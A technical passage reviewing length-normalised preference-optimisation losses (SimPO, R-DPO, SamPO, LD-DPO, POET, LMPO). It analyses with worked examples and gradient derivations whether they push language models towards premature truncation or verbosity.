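Gupta and colleagues object that dividing by length is not enough, but they still do it in their own method. A reference-free loss on summed log-probabilities rewards chosen answers for being short, because the sum falls with every token. They formalise this point as Lemma 5 and divide by length to remove the advantage.

Meng and colleagues predicted the opposite from the same arithmetic, and their unnormalised model did become long-winded. An incentive in the score is therefore weak evidence of what a trained model will write, and this limitation also applies to the argument against averages.

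### The conjecture that longer answers are more predictable

URSLA stands for Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion. Uncertainty here means the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed, $\overline{LP}(y) = -\bar\ell_\theta(y)$.

The conjecture is that, for some set of answers 𝒴, uncertainty per token falls as length grows:

$$\frac{\partial\, \overline{LP}(y)}{\partial\, |y|} < 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in \mathcal{Y}$$

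Length changes in whole tokens, so the derivative amounts to the change in the average when an answer gains one token. The average falls whenever the new token is easier to predict than the earlier tokens were on average, even if it is no easier than the token just before it.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way early words constrain later ones. The opening of a recipe could lead to many different dishes. By the tenth step, the text already contains the ingredients, units and numbering, and the model can predict many of the remaining tokens from them.

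Their supporting figure shows that uncertainty per token on UltraFeedback falls as answers get longer, for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. An earlier version of the paper gives numbers for Mistral-7B on the Alpaca benchmark. The last column here converts each average into the probability of a typical token.

| Length (apparently in tokens) | Average uncertainty per token | Probability of a typical token |
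|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.61 |
| 201 | 0.391 | 0.68 |
| 401 | 0.373 | 0.69 |
| 801 | 0.344 | 0.71 |
| 1,001 | 0.336 | 0.71 |

About two thirds of the decline occurs between the first two rows. Meng and colleagues found positive correlations between length and average log-probability, which independently support the pattern.

### From the conjecture to an incentive

Lemma 6 concerns what Gupta and colleagues call negative answers, those with a reward at or below the mean for their prompt. In a preference pair, that is the rejected answer. The lemma assumes a loss L that falls as a rejected answer becomes less probable per token, which is true of any loss that pushes down the answer's average log-probability. Under the conjecture, shorter answers are less probable per token. The chain rule combines the two:

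$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial |y|} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \overline{LP}(y)}}_{\text{negative}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial\, \overline{LP}(y)}{\partial |y|}}_{\text{negative}} > 0$$

A positive derivative means that the loss falls when the rejected answer gets shorter. The calculation makes no use of the answer's content.

For SimPO, the size of the first factor is β·σ(γ − d), where d is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. It approaches β when the rejected answer's reward is much higher, and shrinks towards zero as d increases. The incentive to shorten is therefore greatest on the pairs the model ranks most wrongly.

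A model that took the shortcut would learn less from those pairs, because the training loss would fall before the model had learned to avoid the mistakes in the rejected answers. A model that had learned to stop early on poor answers might also stop early on adequate ones, because no label marks an answer as bad while the model is writing it for a user.

Lemma 6 covers only rejected answers, and the same chain rule gives the opposite result for chosen ones. The loss falls as a chosen answer becomes more predictable, so under the conjecture the loss also falls as that answer gets longer. If the argument is right, answers like the rejected ones will get shorter and answers like the chosen ones will get longer, so the average length could move either way.

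### A worked example

A rejected answer of 200 tokens might have a log-probability of −1.2 for each of the first 50 tokens and −0.6 for each of the other 150, so the sum is −150 and the average is −0.75. If the answer ends after token 50, the sum is −60 and the average is −1.2.

Suppose the chosen answer also has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.75 per token, and SimPO is applied with β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. Against the full rejected answer, the two rewards are equal and the loss is −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97. After the rejected answer is cut short, the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2.5 × 0.45 = 1.125, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.625), or 0.43.

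The table adds some intermediate cuts. Its last column uses sums instead of averages, with β at 0.0125 (2.5 divided by 200) so that both versions start from the same loss.

| Tokens kept | Sum | Average | SimPO loss | SimPO loss with sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −150 | −0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 150 | −120 | −0.80 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 100 | −90 | −0.90 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| 50 | −60 | −1.20 | 0.43 | 1.80 |
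| 25 | −30 | −1.20 | 0.43 | 2.13 |

Cutting the rejected answer at token 50 reduces the loss by more than half when scores are averaged over tokens, even though the 50 remaining tokens are as probable as before. To reach the same loss without cutting, training would have to lower the probability of the typical token in the rejected answer from 0.47 to 0.30. When scores are summed instead, the cut raises the rejected answer's score from −150 to −60 and nearly doubles the loss, so training with an unnormalised loss would discourage it.

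The proof of Lemma 6 treats lowering an answer's probability as equivalent to raising its uncertainty per token. That is correct while the length stays fixed, but when the length changes, probability and uncertainty per token can both rise. Here, the cut answer is far more probable as a whole than the full one, yet the averaged loss scores it as less probable.

Cutting does not always help, even with averages. If an answer of n tokens keeps its first k, with average log-probability a, and loses the rest, with average b, its overall average changes by

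$$\frac{n-k}{n}\,(a-b)$$

This is negative only when the deleted tokens were more predictable than the ones that remain. In the example it is 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.45. An answer that is equally predictable throughout has the same average wherever it ends.

The example leaves out the EOS token's probability. Both the full and the cut answer end with an EOS token, which counts towards the sum and the length. If the model gives that token a log-probability of −8 after token 50, the cut answer averages −1.33. If the model is certain to stop there, the average is −1.18. Either way, the average is well below −0.75, so the cut version has the lower loss.

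The drop in predictability is also much steeper in the example than in the Alpaca measurements, where going from 1,001 tokens to 201 raises uncertainty from 0.336 to 0.391. With the same β and γ, and chosen and rejected answers that start with equal length-normalised scores, that change would lower the SimPO loss only from 0.97 to 0.89. Some answers surely have steeper drops than the average, so their gain could be larger, but a typical gain is probably closer to a tenth of the loss than to half of it.

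### Which normalised losses the argument covers

Gupta and colleagues say that ORPO and LN-DPO share this weakness with SimPO. The argument fits ORPO because its preference term compares averages, and the cut at token 50 lowers that term from 0.69 to 0.39. ORPO's supervised term stays the same because it involves only the chosen answer.

The argument applies much less well to LN-DPO, which subtracts the reference model's average log-probability, so an ending that is easy to predict under both models largely cancels out. At the start of training, the loss is the same wherever the rejected answer ends. Later, cutting the rejected answer short lowers the loss only if its early tokens have lost more probability, relative to the reference model, than its late ones. The conjecture is about how predictable tokens are, and it gives no reason to expect early tokens to lose more.

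### Short training data as a second cause

In the appendix, Gupta and colleagues give another reason to expect early stopping, which doesn't depend on the conjecture. People tend to write briefly because annotators get tired and a short reply is often enough, but users of a finished model may want detailed explanations. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model trained mostly on short examples could learn to treat an early EOS token as normal. They add that a model that stops early avoids the difficulty of generating a long, coherent answer.

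This argument is weaker than the lemma. A preference loss contains no term for computation, so using less computation can't lower it. Gupta and colleagues also describe human-written data, but they trained their models on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers written by language models. People did supply the preference labels for the dialogues and summaries that Park and colleagues measured, but the chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, which should, if anything, push a model towards longer answers.

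### What the conjecture leaves open

The conjecture is almost certainly true, because it covers only a "non-empty subset" of answers and one answer with the right profile is enough to satisfy it. Lemma 6 needs a much stronger claim. Its proof applies the inequality to every rejected answer, and nothing in the conjecture guarantees that rejected answers belong to the subset.

Gupta and colleagues say the conjecture may fail when the domain shifts, the text is incoherent or the prompt is adversarial, and they call for empirical checks in each domain. An earlier version of the paper also mentions complex reasoning. Incoherence and faulty reasoning are awkward exceptions because answers are often rejected for them. An answer that becomes incoherent halfway through may also become harder to predict, and cutting it at that point would then raise its average log-probability and therefore the loss.

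The shortcut is more likely with padded answers, because repetition is easy to predict. But removing padding from a bad answer is not premature truncation. Showing harm would require rejected answers whose endings are both predictable and necessary, such as the last steps of a routine procedure.

A more serious problem is that the figure compares different answers, whereas the lemma needs one answer at several lengths. Suppose a dataset contains 50-token opinions, with every token at −1.2, and 200-token computer programs, with every token at −0.75. A plot of the two groups together would show uncertainty falling with length, as the figure does. Yet cutting a program to 50 tokens would leave its average at −0.75 and the loss unchanged. The correlations that Meng and colleagues report have the same limitation, because they also compare different answers.

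Researchers could test this directly by following the running average within each rejected answer, token by token, and counting how often the early part is less predictable than the rest. This would take little extra computation, because the loss already requires all the log-probabilities involved. The explanation that early words constrain later ones makes it plausible that many answers would show the pattern, but the figure can't show how many, or how strongly.

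Gupta and colleagues also now state their conclusion more firmly. In the abstract of an earlier version, they wrote that plain length normalisation "can still incentivize length-based shortcuts". By November 2025, they were describing the shortcut there as a demonstrated failure mode in which models learn to truncate. The lemma is essentially the same in both versions, and it supports the earlier wording better. It shows that cutting the end off a rejected answer would lower the loss if the deleted ending was more predictable than what remains, but not that gradient descent on fixed answers can exploit this.

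## The case for correcting length in other ways

Several groups accept that length distorts preference training but correct it without relying on a plain average over tokens. Some penalise length explicitly, while others compare equal numbers of tokens, discount the end of the longer answer, or cut that end off before training. One newer method keeps the average and adds a margin that depends on length. Gupta and colleagues asked whether a model trained with SimPO could lower the loss by stopping early, and the same question applies to all of these methods.

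### A penalty for length: R-DPO

Park and colleagues blame the labels and the way a trained model extrapolates from them. They scored answers with DPO's implicit reward and compared the scores with the answers' length. Length had little or no correlation with the scores for answers from the preference data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variance in scores for the trained models' own answers. The models seem to extrapolate a slight preference for length in the data into a strong one on new answers.

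Their method, R-DPO, returns to the RLHF objective and subtracts α from the reward for every token. The best possible model then becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big)\Big)$$

Solving for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

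The plus sign is correct, even though it raises the margin of a pair whose chosen answer is longer. The lengths are constants, so training can't change the added term, and a higher margin just means a smaller gradient. If the answers have 400 and 100 tokens and α is 0.01, the term is +3 when the long answer is the chosen one and −3 when the short one is. At the start of training, the loss is 0.05 in the first case and 3.05 in the second, compared with 0.69 for both under DPO. The second pair gets about 20 times the weight of the first.

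R-DPO penalises length directly, so it can also encourage stopping early. Suppose the last step in a set of instructions takes 40 tokens. With α at 0.01, those tokens reduce the reward by 0.4. The optimal policy will then drop the step more often than the reference model does, unless the step adds more than 0.4 to the hidden reward, which corresponds to raters preferring the complete answer at least 60% of the time. With α at 0.05, the penalty is 2 and the threshold is 88%. The judges in Soumik's test preferred complete answers to cut ones in 88% to 100% of cases, so the lower setting should preserve obviously necessary content, but the higher one might not.

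Park and colleagues saw no such damage. With α at 0.01 for the dialogues and 0.05 for the Reddit summaries, R-DPO's answers were still slightly longer on average than the starting model's. When GPT-4 compared the answers with the chosen ones in the data, R-DPO's win rate was a little above DPO's on dialogues and a little below it on summaries. Neither difference was statistically significant. At equal average length, R-DPO's advantage over DPO was close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. That comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because the DPO runs with equally short answers used a large β, which also kept them closer to the reference model.

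Changes during training are better evidence. On the dialogues, DPO almost doubled the length of the starting model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and divergence from the reference model kept rising. The R-DPO run barely lengthened its answers, improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and less than 40% of DPO's divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. They tested only one model size and two fairly small datasets.

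Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) report a less reassuring result in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which compares R-DPO with their own method. They trained six models on UltraFeedback with α at 0.05. At that setting, a difference of 100 tokens adds 5 to the margin, so a pair whose chosen answer is longer by that much has almost no effect on training. R-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were shorter than the starting model's for five of the six models. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to 80 questions, R-DPO scored below DPO for five of the six. The lower scores could reflect lost content or a judge that favours longer answers. A smaller α might have avoided the problem.

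### Does DPO's own loss depend on length?

Lu and colleagues argue that biased labels are only part of the cause. They write DPO's margin token by token. With δ_t for the change in a token's log-probability relative to the reference model, it is:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \delta_t(y_w) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \delta_t(y_l)$$

The two sums have different numbers of terms whenever the answers differ in length, so a longer answer can get a larger reward just because it has more tokens. SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, and sums δ_t over only those tokens.

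Suppose one answer in a pair has 100 tokens and the other has 400, and training has so far raised the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.03 and of every rejected token by 0.01, with β at 0.1. If the chosen answer is the long one, its DPO reward is 0.1 × 400 × 0.03 = 1.2, the rejected answer's is 0.1, and the margin is 1.1. If the chosen answer is the short one, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, so the margin is −0.1 and DPO ranks the pair wrongly, although every chosen token has gained more than every rejected one. R-DPO, with α at 0.01, adds 3 to the first margin and subtracts 3 from the second.

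| Loss | Margin, long answer chosen | Loss value | Margin, short answer chosen | Loss value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.1 | 0.29 | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| R-DPO | 4.1 | 0.02 | −3.1 | 3.14 |
| SamPO | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

Only SamPO scores the pair the same way in both cases. R-DPO is designed to widen the gap between the two margins, so that the model learns mostly from pairs with short chosen answers.

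DPO's loss does depend on length, but not always in the direction that Lu and colleagues describe. If training instead lowers the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.01 and each rejected token by 0.03, the two DPO margins in the table swap, and the pair with the short chosen answer has the inflated margin. If training raises chosen tokens and lowers rejected ones by equal amounts, length makes no difference to the margin.

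Lu and colleagues also claim that pairs with inflated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but in their formula a pair's weight falls as its margin rises. In the table, DPO therefore gives the pair with the long chosen answer about half the weight of the other. However, long chosen answers contribute more terms to the gradient, which favours them, so the net effect is hard to predict from the formula.

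Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each of two sets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The figures are averages over five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, on which the starting model scored 49.7.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
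|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed when trained on the pairs with short chosen answers, but SamPO did not. Both losses used the same pairs, so the labels alone can't explain the collapse. Most of the drop came from IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a minimum number of words. DPO scored 6.0 there, against 37.2 for the starting model. A model that had learned to stop very early would do badly on this test, but Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for these runs, so the cause could equally be something else, such as garbled output.

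### What sampling tokens does to answers

SamPO's effect on length varied between models and tasks. Tulu 2's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 262 tokens before preference training. After training on all of UltraFeedback, they averaged 372 tokens with DPO and 339 with SamPO, and the LC win rate was 15.0% with DPO and 17.6% with SamPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO left the average at about 420 tokens, and SamPO reduced it to 375 and raised the LC win rate from 23.2% to 32.0%.

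Lu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the dialogues and Reddit summaries that Park and colleagues had used. On dialogues, DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens and SamPO's 113. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so most of DPO's answers probably reached that limit, and the difference might be larger without it. On summaries, DPO's outputs were shorter, averaging 54 tokens to SamPO's 70. SamPO had the higher win rate against the starting model on both tasks.

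In the same test, R-DPO barely shortened the dialogue answers, contrary to what Park and colleagues had found. The answers averaged 246 tokens, but this figure matches another method's to the second decimal place, so it may be a copying error.

SamPO is similar to length normalisation. The expected sum of the log-ratios in a random sample of tokens is the sample size times the answer's average log-ratio per token, so SamPO's margin is, on average, LN-DPO's margin multiplied by the length of the shorter answer. Lu and colleagues also tried an averaged version that multiplies by the mean length of the two answers. On Tulu 2, its LC win rate was 14.5% and its answers averaged 283 tokens. They prefer sampling because, they argue, averaging removes the variation among tokens, but the difference in scale might matter just as much.

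Because of this similarity, SamPO is about as exposed to the early-stopping shortcut as LN-DPO, and much less exposed than SimPO. When the rejected answer is already shorter, cutting it further reduces the number of tokens compared, which shrinks the margin. This would raise the loss for a pair that the model ranks correctly.

The behaviour of trained models is less clear-cut. When Lu and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01 in one-epoch runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SamPO's average answer length fell from 420 tokens to 317. The LC win rate rose from 29.1% to 33.1%, but the raw win rate fell from 27.9% to 24.8%. This pattern could arise because the shorter answers lost padding or because they lost content.

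Human judgements favour SamPO more clearly. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference samples, and 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect.

| Task | Before preference training | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 81.3% | 85.3% | 87.5% |
| Logical reasoning | 69.5% | 73.3% | 83.6% |
| Role-play | 59.1% | 57.4% | 63.6% |

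Frequent truncation should have lowered SamPO's scores here, particularly on reasoning problems, where an answer that stops early may never reach the solution. But the annotators gave only a pass or a fail, so they could have passed answers that were correct but lacked detail.

### Discounting the end of the longer answer: LD-DPO

Liu and colleagues also locate the problem in DPO's loss, but they give a different derivation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the two derivatives stand in this ratio:

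$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

A long answer has a very small probability, so when the chosen answer is the long one, its derivative is much larger than the rejected answer's. They conclude that DPO mainly makes long chosen answers more likely, but when the rejected answer is the long one, DPO only learns to avoid it and does not favour the short one.

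The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If every token has probability 0.6, the ratio for a chosen answer of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100 is about 10⁶⁶, and no training run shows an imbalance like that. The derivative is huge only because it is taken with respect to a tiny probability, which has to change by only a tiny amount. Gradient descent works through log-probabilities, and the two derivatives with respect to those are equal in size, whatever the lengths. The only remaining dependence on length is through the number of terms, which Lu and colleagues had already described.

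The remedy stands up better than the derivation. LD-DPO counts the first m tokens of each answer in full, where m is the length of the shorter one, and multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a factor κ between 0 and 1 (which Liu and colleagues call α):

$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \kappa \sum_{t > m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

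With κ at 1 this is DPO, and with κ at 0 the excess disappears. In the example of 100 and 400 tokens, applying a κ of 0.5 to both the trained and the reference model gives margins of 0.65 and 0.05. These are closer together than DPO's 1.1 and −0.1, but they are not equal to each other, whereas SamPO's are. Liu and colleagues keep part of the excess because extra text can contain real reasons to prefer an answer.

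They report answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's. LD-DPO had the highest LC win rate in all six of their settings, and these are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Base: LC win rate | Base: tokens | Base: MT-Bench | Instruct: LC win rate | Instruct: tokens | Instruct: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 167 | 6.08 | 38.3% | 326 | 7.36 |
| DPO | 12.6% | 235 | 6.38 | 40.2% | 393 | 7.61 |
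| R-DPO | 12.2% | 155 | 6.18 | 41.1% | 318 | 7.54 |
| SimPO | 10.0% | 194 | 6.24 | 39.1% | 374 | 7.36 |
| SamPO | 14.6% | 200 | 6.12 | 40.8% | 368 | 7.50 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% | 144 | 6.45 | 44.0% | 308 | 7.74 |

On AlpacaEval 2, models trained with LD-DPO gave answers with fewer tokens than the starting model's in all six settings, so the method did more than undo DPO's verbosity. Models trained with SimPO or SamPO gave longer answers than the starting model in all six.

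LD-DPO's answers were shorter than before training, but the other benchmarks give little evidence that they lost content. LD-DPO also had the highest MT-Bench score in every setting. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, its Llama-3-8B-Instruct model won 28.0% of comparisons with answers averaging 485 tokens, while the DPO model won 27.6% with answers averaging 560. If LD-DPO had been removing necessary steps, the Arena-Hard judge should have marked its answers down.

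The comparison between methods is less reliable. Liu and colleagues tried κ at intervals of 0.1 and report the best result for each model, while R-DPO and SimPO each had one fixed setting. SimPO also performs worse than DPO on both Llama-3 models here, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues found, so the competing methods may not have performed as well as they could.

Long rejected answers seem to contribute as much to verbosity as long chosen answers, though Liu and colleagues named the chosen answers as the main cause. In their ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, discounting the excess only in chosen answers shortened the average output by 41 tokens relative to DPO, discounting it only in rejected answers shortened it by 42, and doing both shortened it by 85.

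The best κ was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat, 0.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The best values for the base models were 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models are less sensitive to length, though three model families are little evidence for this. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the reduction in length came between κ = 1 and κ = 0.5. Below 0.5, answers became only slightly shorter and scores fell.

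### Cutting both answers before training: POET

If κ is 0, LD-DPO ignores everything past the length of the shorter answer. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the same procedure, called POET, for a different reason. POET cuts both answers to the shorter one's length and can then train with any preference loss, so it adds no setting to tune.

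They argue that the first tokens of an answer largely determine its quality, because a model writes them with the least context and every later token builds on them. DPO and SimPO give those tokens no more weight than the hundreds that follow. Although the cut isn't meant to reduce verbosity, it falls at a different point in each pair, so a model trained on cut pairs has to separate good answers from bad ones at many different lengths, including short ones.

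The POET paper's proof that cutting leaves the optimum unchanged assumes that the two answers have about the same expected future reward after the cut. The paper tests this by having models complete answers from prefixes of increasing length and scoring the completions. The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers appeared early and then levelled off. The paper also reports that completions of the cut answer kept its rank against the shorter answer in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data. This check slightly favours POET, because POET trains on the cut text and not on a completion.

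In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide independent support for the idea that early tokens carry most of the preference. They trained reward models on only the first part of each answer. On one dataset, accuracy on a standard test was 75.9% with full answers, 76.4% with the first 40% of each answer and 69.9% with the first quarter. On another, it rose from 66.0% with full answers to 72.2% with the first half. They regard this as a warning, because training on truncated answers may improve the metrics while moving a model further from what people want. A label that can be predicted from the first half of an answer may contain little information about whether the second half was complete.

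A cut can also remove the part that made one answer better. If the rejected answer gives two steps and stops, while the chosen answer gives the same two and then a third, the cut texts differ only at the last position, where the rejected answer has an EOS token and the chosen answer has the first word of step three. The cut always removes the longer answer's ending, so POET never trains the model on how long answers end. If the training code appended an EOS token to the cut text, it would also teach the model to stop mid-sentence.

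The results for the trained models are mixed. Each cell in the table shows the result with whole answers first, then the result with cut answers. The lengths are from AlpacaEval 2 and appear to be in characters.

| Model and loss | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base, DPO | 13.9%, 29.5% | 11.2%, 22.1% | 11.2%, 14.6% | 1,513, 1,442 |
| Mistral-7B Base, SimPO | 22.0%, 25.3% | 19.8%, 24.3% | 16.0%, 17.4% | 1,762, 1,899 |
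| Llama-3-8B Base, DPO | 16.9%, 28.4% | 14.4%, 21.4% | 18.6%, 25.5% | 1,644, 1,403 |
| Llama-3-8B Base, SimPO | 28.0%, 33.8% | 25.3%, 32.3% | 13.5%, 14.8% | 1,777, 1,964 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 65.9%, 70.4% | 63.3%, 58.2% | 36.3%, 29.1% | 1,998, 1,615 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 68.1%, 70.1% | 62.4%, 57.9% | 29.9%, 25.7% | 1,805, 1,609 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, DPO | 78.4%, 79.7% | 76.1%, 72.2% | 61.2%, 61.7% | 2,026, 1,756 |
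| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, SimPO | 78.5%, 80.1% | 73.7%, 74.5% | 58.6%, 61.6% | 1,854, 1,860 |

On the two base models, cutting raised all three win rates, and DPO's answers became shorter as they improved, so truncation probably doesn't explain the shortening. With SimPO, answers became longer in three of the four settings, which is hard to explain if cutting generally teaches models to stop early.

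Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the exception. Its LC win rates rose, but its raw win rates fell by about 5 points and its Arena-Hard results by 4 to 7. Its answers were 11% to 19% shorter than when it was trained on whole answers, and also shorter than the starting model's. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to judges that favour longer answers. Missing content would produce the same figures, and it would be a serious fault on Arena-Hard's technical questions. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether content is missing.

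### A margin that depends on length: LMPO

LMPO, from Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, is the odd one out, because it still divides by length. It takes SimPO's loss and adds a second margin that changes from pair to pair. With $\bar\ell_\theta$ again for the average log-probability, each answer first gets an adjusted probability:

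$$\tilde p(y) = \exp\!\Big(\bar\ell_\theta(y)\cdot\frac{|y_w| + |y_l|}{2|y|}\Big)$$

The two adjusted probabilities then determine the margin:

$$m = \big(1 - \tilde p(y_w)\big)\Big(1 - \big(\tilde p(y_w) - \tilde p(y_l)\big)^5\Big)$$

Li and colleagues standardise m by its mean and standard deviation over training, which gives $\bar m$, and subtract it with weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LMPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{1}{1 + h\,e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_l) - \lambda\,\bar m$$

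They describe the constant h as a home advantage for the rejected answer, by analogy with sport. The logarithm of h is equal to SimPO's target margin, γ.

The factor in the first formula is new. For a pair of answers with 100 and 400 tokens, it is 2.5 for the short answer and 0.625 for the long one. If both have an average log-probability of −0.4, their adjusted probabilities are 0.37 and 0.78. The margin m is 0.64 when the short answer is the chosen one and 0.22 when the long one is. LMPO therefore requires a bigger lead from short chosen answers and trains harder on those pairs. R-DPO has a similar but stronger effect. The margin also shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable, which discourages lowering the probability of both answers together.

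LMPO does not remove the incentive that Gupta and colleagues describe. In the earlier example of a 200-token rejected answer cut to 50 tokens, LMPO's loss would fall as SimPO's did, and m would also drop from 0.53 to 0.35, lowering the loss further.

On AlpacaEval 2, LMPO's answers were 25% and 20% shorter than those from Li and colleagues' own runs of SimPO on the two Mistral-7B models, but its raw win rate was 1.6 and 3.7 points lower. Its LC win rate was 20.9% against SimPO's 17.7% on the Base model, and level with SimPO's on the Instruct model. However, Meng and colleagues had reported 21.5% for SimPO on that Base model, so the gain may come from a weak run of SimPO. Li and colleagues copied most of the other baseline figures, including R-DPO's, from Meng and colleagues, so their table does not retest those methods.

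LMPO's length factor didn't always control length. On Llama-3-8B Base, removing it shortened Arena-Hard answers from 1,114 to 843 tokens and lowered the win rate from 30.1% to 27.9%. Li and colleagues suspect that a tokeniser change, which sometimes inserted a duplicate start token, inflated lengths for this model. They also concede that LMPO does poorly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

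The test of λ on Mistral-7B Base is the best sign that LMPO removes padding and not substance. Raising λ from 0.05 to 1.0 shortened the average answer by 23%, while the raw win rate stayed between 14.6% and 15.0%. A judge that favours length would normally give lower scores to answers that much shorter, and also to answers with missing content.

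## Can training on fixed answers teach a model to stop early?

Lemma 6 shows that a normalised loss would fall if a rejected answer lost its predictable ending. In off-policy training, however, the rejected answer is stored text, so no change to the model's parameters can shorten it, and gradient descent cannot lower the loss this way.

The chain rule shows where the argument breaks. With θ for the model's parameters, the loss could depend on θ through the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and through the answer's length:

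$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}\cdot\frac{d \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}{d\theta} \;+\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial |y|}\cdot\frac{d|y|}{d\theta}$$

The lemma establishes the sign of ∂L/∂|y|. The update multiplies this derivative by d|y|/dθ, which is zero for a stored answer, whose length is fixed, so its sign doesn't affect the update. If models trained on fixed pairs do learn to stop early, the cause must be in the sum over tokens, particularly in how training changes the probability of the EOS token.

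### The push on each answer's own EOS token

Meng and colleagues derive the gradient of SimPO's loss in an appendix. The derivative of −log σ(u) is −σ(−u), and here u is the difference between the two rewards minus γ. For one pair, an update therefore moves the model in this direction:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta s\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]$$

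$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) + \beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The factor s lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly. Training pushes every token of the chosen answer up with weight βs/|y_w| and every token of the rejected answer down with weight βs/|y_l|.

Because an answer's tokens include its EOS token, training on a rejected answer makes the model less likely to stop where that answer stopped, and training on a chosen answer makes it more likely to stop where that one did. This is nearly the opposite of the shortcut, in which the model learns to end bad answers sooner.

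How the two pushes compare depends on the answers' lengths. The appendix formula treats each answer as a whole, so the token-level figures here are a separate calculation based on it. They use β = 2.5, which Meng and colleagues chose for their Instruct models, and omit s, which is the same for both answers in a pair.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Push on chosen answer's EOS | Push on rejected answer's EOS | Sum |
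|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 400 tokens | +0.025 | −0.00625 | +0.01875 |
| 200 tokens | 200 tokens | +0.0125 | −0.0125 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | 100 tokens | +0.00625 | −0.025 | −0.01875 |

SimPO's gradient pushes the model towards stopping at the end of the chosen answer and away from stopping at the end of the rejected one. Each push is scaled by 1/|y|, where |y| is the answer's length, so the sum favours stopping when the chosen answer is shorter and discourages it when the chosen answer is longer. LN-DPO has the same 1/|y| factors. DPO's gradient does not, so with β at 0.1 the pushes are +0.1 and −0.1 whatever the lengths, and they cancel.

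Training pushes the model towards stopping after good answers and away from stopping after bad ones. Adding these two effects makes sense only to the extent that the model treats the two endings alike. The endings follow different texts, and a model that can tell those texts apart would learn to stop more readily after good answers and less readily after bad ones, which could make its poor answers longer.

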